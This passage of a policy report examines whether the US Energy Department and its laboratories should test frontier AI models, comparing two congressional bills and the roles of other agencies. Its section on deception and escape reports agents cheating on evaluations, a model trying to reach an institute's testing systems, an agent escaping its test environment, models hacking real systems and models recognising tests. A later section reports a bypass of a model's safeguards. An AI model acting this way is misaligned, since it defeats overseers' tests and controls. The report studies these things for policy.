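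Studies like this take too long to be used in deciding whether a company may release a model. By the time the paper appeared in December 2025, OpenAI had replaced o1 with newer models. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend running a few large studies to find out exactly where a model helps people, then turning the findings into quick automated tests for later models. The department has the laboratories, staff and ethics boards to do this, but so do many universities. The Los Alamos researchers paid for their pilot from the laboratory's internal research fund and a fellowship, so the pilot does not show that the department has a standing program.

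Private groups have already done larger studies. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that in a mid-2025 laboratory trial, AI helped novices less than many experts had predicted. It also recommends repeating the trial regularly, since both the models and people's skill at using them keep improving.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, which the testing company Scale AI developed with CAISI. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private. CAISI got this specialized test without using a weapons laboratory,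 although judging the most dangerous answers might still require people with security clearances.

### Hacking and the power grid

The department has a more distinctive role in cybersecurity because its laboratories can study how cyberattacks affect physical equipment. Power stations and water plants rely on industrial control systems, the computers that open valves and switch circuits. Tudor (2025) told a House committee that these systems often run for 30 to 40 years and are slow to receive modern security. Researchers need replicas of them because testing attacks on a working plant would be dangerous.

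Idaho National Laboratory has a full-scale test grid that can carry up to 138 kilovolts. In 2007, researchers there showed that a cyberattack could physically destroy a diesel generator. Huffman (2025), in *TAIGR*, describes a newer program there to test AI that helps run power grids. The laboratory's staff worry that such a system could recommend a plausible but disastrous action, or that an attacker could manipulate its data. Utilities and suppliers take part voluntarily, and the program tests products for the grid rather than every new frontier model.

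Livermore has built two systems for testing AI in the energy sector. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced the first, Mjölnir, in April. Companies can upload a model to it and measure how easily an attacker could make the model misbehave or leak private data. The department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduced the second, Stormbreaker, three months later. It tests language models and AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) in simulated power and industrial systems. Researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the model's instructions or tools, or make a task harder until the model fails.

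Stormbreaker is closer to what the broader proposals need, because its users can also study how well a model would help an attacker. An adapted version could test whether a new frontier model is better than its predecessor at attacking a power system. But the department announced both systems without test results, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well they work.

In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a set of hacking tools and asked it to reconstruct known attacks on a realistic model of a water treatment plant. Defenders reconstruct attacks to check whether new protections work. The laboratory's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that an attack with more than 100 steps took three hours to reconstruct instead of the usual weeks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend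 critical infrastructure* reports that when one of the tools failed, Claude found another known way to get past the same security feature.

The laboratory estimated the time saving itself, without having a human team do the same job. Its researchers had also built some of the tools for Claude in advance, so the test does not show what an amateur could achieve with an ordinary chatbot. Even so, Anthropic says it could not have run the experiment alone because it lacked the equipment and specialists. The laboratory manages the model plant for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, so another department can already use this expertise without DOE being put in charge of AI testing.

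Most hacking has nothing to do with power stations, and the National Security Agency (NSA) has much more experience with it than DOE. NSA breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, so its staff know how skilled attackers work. Biden's 2024 testing order reflected this difference by giving NSA the classified tests of hacking ability and DOE the nuclear ones. NSA kept a leading role under Trump's replacement for that order. The White House also finalized voluntary hacking tests in August 2026, following Executive Order 14409 (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

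*U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (Department of Energy, 2024) lists NSA, CISA, NIH and ten of the department's laboratories as early members of the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI could therefore ask NSA how well a model breaks into computers and a national laboratory what an intruder could then do to the grid.

### Deception, escape and self-improvement

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot easily stop it. Testers look for early signs, such as a model that lies to its operator, leaves the environment it is supposed to stay in, or improves itself without permission. No national laboratory appears to have published tests of frontier models for any of these signs.

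The laboratories study AI security, but mostly how to protect AI systems from people who might attack them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes a center that looks for ways an outsider could attack an AI system, using one of the world's fastest supercomputers to probe models on a very large scale. The list of AI tests in the Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* covers weapons and cyber threats to the power grid, but not loss of control. The laboratories may have done classified work on loss of control, but Congress cannot cite that work in a public debate.

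CAISI built a program to search the records of its past tests for cheating by AI agents. On a public set of 40 hacking exercises, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up a solution online, and one in which o3 had. Looking up solutions is a mild form of cheating, but it still makes a model look more capable than it is, so anyone testing agents, including the department, would need to check for it.

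*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. In one case, according to The Decoder, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems. The institute also worked with Oxford researchers on a test of whether agents can escape from a container, a common software enclosure, as described in Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026). In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage by four frontier models working as coding assistants on safety research and confirmed no cases.

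Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes tests of deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published work on these dangers, some of it with Apollo Research.

These testers also have serious problems, chiefly that models recognize tests. The news site Forkast reports that in Apollo Research's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized tests just as often but written about them less. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers now need to examine the inside of a model as well as its answers.

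Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked real systems after a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator left them connected to the internet. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) notes that in both cases the companies had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards, and that the models were trying to complete their assigned tests.

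The department could help with this problem because its weapons laboratories have decades of experience with computer networks that have no connection to the internet. Such a network would have kept these models away from other people's systems, but a model without internet access may find it easier to guess that it is being tested. The department also has a growing reason of its own to learn these methods, since it is already deploying AI agents across its laboratories and plans a broader network of them, according to *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026).

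### Who should run which test

Senator Maria Cantwell released her framework for AI regulation in October 2026. At the time, an anonymous Democratic aide on the Senate Commerce Committee told Roll Call that testing whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon might require "national security expertise" (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The aide suggested that third parties might be better suited to testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

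The published work mostly supports the aide. The case is clear for nuclear weapons, but much of the expertise in biology belongs to health agencies, universities and companies, so a security agency should not work alone there. Independent testers are well ahead of the national laboratories at testing for deception, but they may still struggle to do it properly because they depend on AI companies for access. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, warns that Apollo, the testing group METR and CAISI all lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests. Congress could fix that by requiring companies to give qualified testers more access, whether or not it gives the department a larger role.

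| Risk | Relevant DOE expertise | Published evidence from DOE laboratories | Who else can do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Biodefense research, working laboratories | Ten-person pilot with OpenAI, inconclusive | CDC, NIH, the Army, universities, private testers |
| Attacks on power and industrial systems | Test grid, replicas of plants, control-system specialists | Water plant experiment with Claude; no results yet from Livermore's two systems | CISA, utilities, equipment makers |
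| General hacking | Some cybersecurity research | Little on frontier models | NSA, CAISI, the UK institute, AI companies |
| Loss of control | Isolated networks, supercomputers | No published tests found | CAISI, the UK institute, Apollo, METR, AI companies |

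## What the bills would require of AI developers

Two bills before Congress would require companies to submit to testing that is now voluntary. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar a company from releasing a model if it refused to take part. Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, who sponsor the narrower ATOMIC Act, have not described any ban or fine.

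### The Senate bill

The text published by the U.S. Congress applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use. The bill does not define "substantially," so it could cover a start-up that retrains another company's large open model. The definition also includes anyone who takes steps to begin a training run, so a company's duties may start before its model exists.

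Each covered developer would have to participate in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program at DOE and give the secretary, on request, whatever the program needs. The secretary could request a model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of how the developer designed and trained it. The secretary could also ask for less, such as supervised access to a model on the developer's own machines.

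The program would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The sponsors list these kinds:

- loss of control
- a risk that an adversary could use the model as a weapon
- a threat to critical infrastructure
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets
- scheming, which means deceiving the people who design or operate the model
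- an attempt at any of these

Some of the definitions are too broad to test against. Loss of control includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that answers in English after a user asks for French would qualify. The department would have to choose a narrower definition to produce meaningful estimates. No laboratory test could measure the erosion of labor markets, because that depends on how thousands of employers use a model.

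The tests would be standardized and classified. Red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers, and methods that match or exceed those real users are likely to try. Where feasible, outside assessors would also test models, some without knowing which model they were testing. The department would give each participant a formal report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them.

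A company that failed to meet either duty could not deploy an advanced system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no maximum fine. The fine would also apply to a company that refused a request, even if it had not released anything. The bill does not specify who would impose the fine or how a company could contest it.

The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the program and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. It would update the plan every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification, licensing and automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The department would also prepare options for managing superintelligence, which could include nationalization. Superintelligence here means an AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks and might escape their control by changing itself.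 The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill has no transition period and does not exempt models already on the market, so the ban would apply from the first day, up to 90 days before companies had a program to join. It also defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". A company's lawyers could argue that a chatbot on the company's own servers never leaves its custody, in which case the ban would not cover most commercial models. On a wider reading, a company could not give an outside group access to an unreleased model for testing until it had joined the program. The sponsors surely intended neither result, and a committee could fix both with a one-sentence amendment.

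### Whether a model has to pass

Accounts of the Senate bill disagree on what it would require of developers. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, a company could not release a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes "testing and approval before deployment". Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, wrote in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that developers would submit systems for testing. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley's staff wrote only that developers would submit product information before deploying.

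The text supports the weaker descriptions, since it contains no safety criteria, passing score or approval step. The program must "offer" testing, and the developer must participate and answer requests. A developer that does both complies with the law, even if the department's report on its model is alarming.

A company might not have to wait for the tests to finish. The bill sets no deadline for the department to complete them and does not define participation. The ban also depends on whether the company complies, and does not require each model to be cleared separately. A company that had joined the program and had no unanswered requests could apparently release several models in a row.

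The secretary would have no legal power to reject a model because of its test results, but could probably delay its release by continuing to ask for materials, because a company that has not answered a request is not in compliance. The materials must be "necessary to carry out the program", so a company could challenge a request in court, but few would want to spend months there with a finished model unreleased.

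### The ATOMIC Act

Maloy and Jacobs introduced their bill, H.R. 9965, on July 27, 2026. According to its official title in U.S. Congress records, the bill would direct NNSA to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program. The national laboratories would test whether a model reveals sensitive nuclear information, gets around its safeguards, deceives people or acts unpredictably when the stakes are high.

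Deseret News lists what the bill would count as an "AI nuclear incident":

- generating information or help that would probably serve to develop, acquire or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material unlawfully
- generating Restricted Data
- loss of control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities
- a foreign adversary or terrorist group gaining access to such a system or interfering with it
- scheming that relates to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles

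Testers can assess the first two by questioning a model in a classified facility, as NNSA has done with Claude. Loss of control of a nuclear facility is a danger mainly where an AI system is connected to the facility, so testers would learn little about it from testing a chatbot. They would need a simulated plant, similar to what Idaho and Livermore have built for the power grid.

Section 3117 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows NNSA to spend its AI money only on its nuclear security missions. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117* notes that other parts of DOE may still run AI research programs for national security, and that outside bodies may use NNSA's resources if they pay the full cost and do not interfere with nuclear work. NNSA could probably run the ATOMIC Act's narrow tests within that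 limit. The Senate bill's tests for lost jobs or damaged civil liberties would have to go to another part of DOE, or someone would have to reimburse NNSA.

Published accounts differ on how spending and computation determine which developers are covered. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says in its summary that the bill applies only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News reports that a developer would qualify through either that spending or a very large amount of computation, and that the bill defines advanced AI as using 10^26 operations per second. "Per second" must be a mistake, because a computer that fast would need 100 billion chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. The figure must refer to the total number of operations used in training.

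Whether the two measures are joined by "and" or "or" matters more. If a chip is busy 40% of the time and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^26 operations costs

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) ÷ 3,600 × $2 ≈ $140 million

A company could thus cross the computing threshold after spending only 7% of the $2 billion, though salaries and failed experiments would raise its real costs. If a company must meet both measures, as the sponsors' summary suggests, one that crossed only the computing threshold would be exempt.

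Covered companies would give DOE "secure access" and technical information. The sponsors promise strong protection for trade secrets, but the Senate bill does not mention it. Patrick Coyle, who writes a blog on chemical security rules, objected in *Review* (2025) that nothing in the Senate bill would stop DOE from sharing what it received, including under the Freedom of Information Act. He overstates the danger, because the act already exempts trade secrets and a separate criminal law forbids federal employees to disclose them without authority. Still, a company handing over its training data would want the bill itself to include protection, along with rules on who may see the data and when DOE must destroy it.

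After a bad result, the program would help develop containment protocols, mitigation strategies and technical standards. The sponsors' summary describes no power for NNSA to block a release or order a repair. Andrew Caprio, Maloy's aide, told Deseret News that the testing is "not putting guardrails on it" and that lawmakers would discuss guardrails later. Within a year, the department would report to Congress on the test results and whether new laws were needed. It would update the report annually until the program ended after seven years.

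Whichever bill led to the test, the government would have other ways to respond to a bad result. If a model gave out Restricted Data, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop the release under the Atomic Energy Act, as it did with *The Progressive* in 1979. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies. A formal warning from a weapons laboratory would be damaging evidence in a later lawsuit against a company that had ignored it.

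### One model under both bills

Suppose both bills become law on March 1, 2027. A company that has invested $5 billion in AI over five years starts training a model on April 1. The run takes 3 × 10^26 operations, or 100 days on 87,000 of the chips described above. The company plans to release the model on September 1.

| Date | Senate bill | ATOMIC Act |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The duties and the ban take effect | The company qualifies by its spending |
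| April 1 | Training starts, and the company probably becomes a covered developer | |
| May 4 | The run passes 10^26 operations | The run passes 10^26 operations |
| May 30 | Last day for DOE to set up the program | |
| July 10 | Training ends | Training ends |
| September 1 | The company may release the model if it has taken part and answered all requests | The sponsors describe no ban on release |
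| February 24, 2028 | Plan for permanent oversight due | |
| March 1, 2028 | | First report to Congress due |
| March 1, 2034 | Program ends | Program ends |

Suppose the company cooperates under the Senate bill, joining the testing program in June and supplying everything the secretary asks for. In August, a red team finds that the model can help an amateur attack a power grid. The department sends the company a report recommending a fix. The company may lawfully ignore the report and release the model on September 1. Under the ATOMIC Act, NNSA would not have looked for that danger unless the grid attack threatened a nuclear facility.

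Now suppose that the secretary asks for the weights by August 14 and the company refuses. Its violation starts on August 15. By the end of August it has lasted 17 days and cost at least $17 million, though nobody outside the company has used the model. The company releases the model anyway on September 1, and hands over the weights on December 1, after another 91 days. The minimum fine is then

(17 + 91) × $1 million = $108 million

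If a court treated the refusal and the release as separate violations, the 91 days would count twice and the minimum fine would be $199 million. That is substantial compared with the training run, which cost about $420 million at $2 per chip-hour. But a company that earned more than $1 million a day from the model would still make more than the minimum fine, so the penalty would deter a small developer much more than a large one.

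A company that had invested only $1.5 billion would have the same duties under the Senate bill, but the ATOMIC Act, as its sponsors describe it, would give NNSA no authority over that company's model.

### Delay

Opponents complain most often that mandatory testing would slow American companies down. Reason argues that Hawley's bill would take time and resources from companies and set the country back in a global race. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to a 2026 discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn. Cato argues that some harms appear only after release, and that developers can then correct them quickly. For example, OpenAI responded after users noticed that one of its models flattered them too much. Cato argues that Blackburn's draft would force companies to delay one release after another while foreign rivals carried on.

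That argument holds for flattery, which a company can fix in a model that runs on its own servers. It is weak when a model can help design a weapon, because the first serious misuse could be irreversible. It also fails for published weights, which nobody can take back.

As written, the Senate bill would cause less delay than these critics expect, because it does not make a company wait for a result. Congress could add such a rule, and the length of the wait would then depend mostly on how many testers the department had. If ten companies each released six covered models or major updates a year, and each test took 30 days, the department would need

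10 × 6 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 5

teams at work every day of the year. With one team, companies would wait for years. The bill provides no new money, as Coyle points out, so a waiting rule would need both funding and a deadline after which a company could release its model without a result. Biden's 2024 order, which gave NNSA 30 days for a first evaluation, would be a reasonable model.

Some of the delay already exists, because the largest companies schedule time for CAISI's voluntary tests. Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests* reports that these include tests of unreleased models. OpenAI has gone further and lobbied for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

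A fixed rule could also be quicker than deciding case by case. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), a group of senators warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models while Chinese ones looked cheaper and more predictable. They asked for a clear public framework but did not endorse either bill. Their warning also applies to the Senate bill, because an energy secretary with an open-ended right to request materials could be just as unpredictable.

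The political resistance goes well beyond these details. When Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not smother American innovation, and President Trump dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world as a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### A veto over new models

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors new technology, called the Senate bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", Reason reports. His colleagues raised the same concern about Blackburn's draft, whose DOE program has the same name and 90-day deadline and requires developers to hand over nearly the same materials. Their paper for the foundation, *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), argues that the creation of CAISI settled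 the debate in favor of voluntary testing and against an "FDA for AI models".

The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration is inaccurate for the Senate bill, because the bill would not require AI companies to show that their models are safe or effective. A drug company must show both before the agency lets it sell a new drug. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), published by an institute that wants much stricter controls on AI, describes the bill as requiring disclosure before deployment.

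Ball's phrase is easier to defend as a description of what the bill might lead to. The department would have to recommend licensing requirements within a year. By then it would have staff and tests, and companies would be used to taking part. Coyle calls the arrangement a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become active regulation. MIRI hopes for much the same outcome, and praises the bill as a proof of concept for mandatory evaluation and a first step toward international controls. But Congress has not yet passed the bill, and would have to pass another law before anyone needed a license.

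Hawley and Blumenthal reply that voluntary arrangements have already failed. In their September letter, which Solender obtained, they cited AI agents that had hacked into public websites and systems, and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Those incidents make a strong case for compulsory testing but are weaker evidence for this bill, because a company could take part fully, read a report that predicted such an attack, and release the model unchanged. The sponsors could fix this by letting the department forbid a release after specified findings, but Ball's description would then be accurate.

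### Many companies' weights in one place

The Foundation for American Innovation also objects to handing over model weights. Weights may be the product of billions of dollars of research, and foreign spies want them. The foundation argues that companies sometimes fail to protect them and that every government copy gives attackers another place to steal them from. It cites several breaches at the department, including one in July 2025 at the Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American nuclear weapons.

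A central store would raise the risk of all the models being stolen at once, as well as the average number stolen. Suppose that five companies each have a 5% chance of having their best model stolen in a given year. The average number stolen is then 0.25 a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all five models are stolen in the same year is 0.05^5, or about 3 in 10 million. Now add a government store that holds all five models and has a 2% chance each year of having them all stolen. The average rises to about 0.35 models a year. The chance of all five being stolen rises to about 2%, more than 60,000 times what it was, even though the store is safer than any of the companies.

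The department can avoid most of that added risk by not keeping a collection of models. Testers could examine one model at a time and delete it afterwards, or work on a company's own machines when the questions are unclassified. The ATOMIC Act's phrase "secure access" seems to allow this. The Senate bill also allows it, because the secretary may ask for model weights but doesn't have to. The most sensitive nuclear tests would still need a copy of the model on a classified system. For those tests, Congress could require a network without an internet connection, a fixed deletion date and a separate system for each company.

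### Models that escape the thresholds

Deseret News asked Caprio about the concern that a law aimed at the largest training runs would miss dangerous models that cost less to make. Caprio replied that many smaller companies train their models on the answers of larger models, a method known as distillation, so testing the large models would effectively test the small ones.

Caprio is partly right. If the weapons laboratories find that a large model has no useful knowledge of weapons, a small model trained only on its answers is unlikely to have any either. However, the small model might be trained on the answers of several large models, or on specialized data that none of them had. It might also acquire a large model's knowledge without its training to refuse. NNSA would therefore need to test the large model with its safeguards removed before anyone could draw conclusions about small models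 trained on its answers.

Distilled models can easily stay below the legal line. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens that a one-trillion-parameter model wrote. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

and producing the text takes another 2 × 10^12 × 10^13, or 2 × 10^25. The Senate bill does not settle whether the second figure counts toward training. It makes no difference here, because the total is 2.6 × 10^25, about a quarter of the threshold.

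Better training methods will also weaken a fixed threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a developer could match the hypothetical 2027 model in 2028 with 10^26 operations, and the threshold covers only models trained with more than that. By the time both programs expired in 2034, about 1.4 × 10^23 operations would be enough. Hawley and Blumenthal anticipated the problem, since the department's plan must account for improvements in efficiency, but the secretary could not lower the threshold without an act of Congress. That restriction protects small developers from an overeager department, but it means the threshold would probably be out of date for much of the program's life.

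If spending alone were enough to meet the ATOMIC Act's $2 billion test, a large company would stay covered however efficient its training became. But a laboratory that built one dangerous model on a small budget would not be covered, and a company near the limit could dispute whether its data centers count as AI development. A better trigger would add a short, inexpensive screening test, which neither bill includes, for smaller models that their developers claim are unusually capable in a dangerous field.

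The Senate bill expressly treats an open-source release as deployment, so the original developer of an open-weight model would have to take part in the testing program before publishing it. The same would apply to anyone who later made substantial changes to the model for commercial use. The department could fine a company that openly changed a model without taking part, but would have little hope of finding a hobbyist or criminal who changed one in private.

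MIRI notes that the Senate bill would miss other models too. It would like companies to disclose models before training them and before using them internally, because a sufficiently capable system could be dangerous even if it is never sold. The bill's definition of a developer may already let the secretary request information that early, but companies would not have to provide it unless asked.

The requirements would be hardest to enforce against foreign developers. The Senate bill doesn't exempt them, so a Chinese company that offered a large model to American customers would in principle have to give DOE its weights on request. It would probably refuse, and the fine would be difficult to collect if the company had no American office or assets. Blackburn's draft would make foreign developers appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, one of the few provisions that the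 Foundation for American Innovation liked. That would help against companies that want American business, but not against one that just posts its weights online. MIRI recommends international agreements for such cases. In the meantime, DOE could download published foreign models and test them without anyone's permission, to at least learn what they can do.

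## How the work overlaps with Commerce and Homeland Security

Either bill would add a compulsory DOE program to voluntary tests that other agencies already run. In late 2026, five federal bodies have a part in deciding who can use a frontier model, or in testing it first:

| Body | Work on frontier models | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce) | Mostly unclassified tests for several dangers | None |
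| Export control office (Commerce) | No regular tests | Can bar foreign users |
| National Security Agency (Defense) | Classified tests of hacking ability | None |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Homeland Security) | Helps design the hacking tests and choose early users | None |
| NNSA (DOE) | Classified nuclear tests | None of its own, though the Justice Department could go to court over Restricted Data |

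President Trump settled much of this division in June 2026, in two directives that treat DOE and Commerce differently. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the agencies in charge of the hacking tests to consult Commerce and does not name DOE. Three days after that order, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security, which is addressed to the secretaries of energy and homeland security, among others, but not to the commerce secretary.

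### CAISI's access and legal basis

CAISI has the widest access to companies' models, but its legal basis is weak because Congress has passed no law creating it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under that name in June 2025, and a later secretary could close it just as easily. It relies on NIST's general authority to do research and develop standards, and on voluntary agreements with companies.

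The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for publishing the results or cover every frontier developer. CAISI partly addressed the limited coverage on May 5, 2026, by signing agreements with three more developers, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

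NIST's slide deck *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) calls CAISI "a central hub for model testing and evaluation" within the government. The slides also list its outside partners, including METR, RAND, several universities and Scale AI, the company behind the DualChem chemistry test. Many partners use cooperative research and development agreements, which Congress created in the 1980s. These let a federal laboratory contribute staff and equipment but not money, and keep some results confidential for up to five years.

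The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days, ABC News reports. His replacement, Chris Fall, left after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. The center's budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

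CAISI may also be leaving Commerce in practice. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think the change could bring the center more attention and money, while critics fear that political staff could soften its findings.

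In October Trump added another layer above all these agencies by making Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responsible for coordinating federal AI policy. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Clayton leads a new "Super Intelligence Force" with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too.

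### Stopping a model with export law

The Commerce Department has already cut off access to AI models once, though CAISI's agreements gave it no power to do so. In June 2026 the department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find software flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Roll Call reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Commerce lifted the controls later that month.

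The warning in this case came from a private company's researchers, not a government test. Export law was also a poor fit, because it protected against misuse by Americans only by accident. A company that could verify nationality would have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to attack a power grid. Still, the case shows that the government can act quickly against a model without a new testing law if someone tells it about the danger.

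### Homeland Security and the "kill switch" bill

Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, protects civilian government networks and advises the companies that run infrastructure. Executive Order 14409 directs it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. CISA therefore has reasons both to widen access to these models and to restrict it. Its work on utilities also overlaps with that of DOE, the lead federal agency for energy-sector security.

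Congress created an office in Homeland Security in 2018 to counter weapons of mass destruction. The office led the department's 2024 report on how AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, so it could be a natural partner for NNSA. In 2025, however, the Trump administration proposed closing it and dividing its work among other parts of the department. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the founding membership list of the TRAINS Taskforce mentions the office.

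The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026, would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit an AI model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $20 million a day. The bill would also require a working way to shut down the most powerful models, and a company without one could owe up to $2 million a day.

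CISA would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers. It knows computer networks well, but it would need help from NNSA to judge whether a model's answers about weapons amounted to an emergency. A shutdown order would not affect weights that a developer had already published.

### The National Security Agency's 30 days

Current policy gives the NSA the clearest testing schedule. Under Executive Order 14409, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for hacking ability. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting CISA's director, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. NIST advises on the overall framework, but the order does not require the NSA to consult it on the threshold.

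A company can ask the government whether a model it is still developing would be covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies. The government and the company choose those partners together. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. EDUCAUSE Review's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days before public release, but industry representatives objected that this would slow their products.

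All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House began talks on next steps after finishing the framework in August. The Congressional Research Service warns that the tests could miss dangerous models if a major developer stays away, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. The order also provides no new money and does not make clear which agency should do which technical work on the benchmark.

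The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes the classified benchmark as a shift from public discussion of AI safety toward operational national security assessment. But the threshold measures only hacking, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but has excellent knowledge of weapons physics would not be covered, and the 30-day period would not apply to it. The order gives NNSA no comparable period for nuclear tests.

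Under the June directives, DOE mostly helps protect American models from theft. NSPM-11 set an October 3 deadline for partnerships with companies for that purpose, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Any joint testing under these partnerships would aim to keep foreign spies away from the models, not to decide whether the models are safe to release.

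### Existing links between DOE and Commerce

In 2024, DOE and NIST agreed to work together on AI testing. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) announced the agreement in October, some months after the two sides signed it. DOE and its laboratories would provide expertise and technical capacity to the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The two departments would study risks to infrastructure, energy security and national security, and develop ways to protect personal and commercial data. They would also develop classified tests of what models know about chemical and biological dangers.

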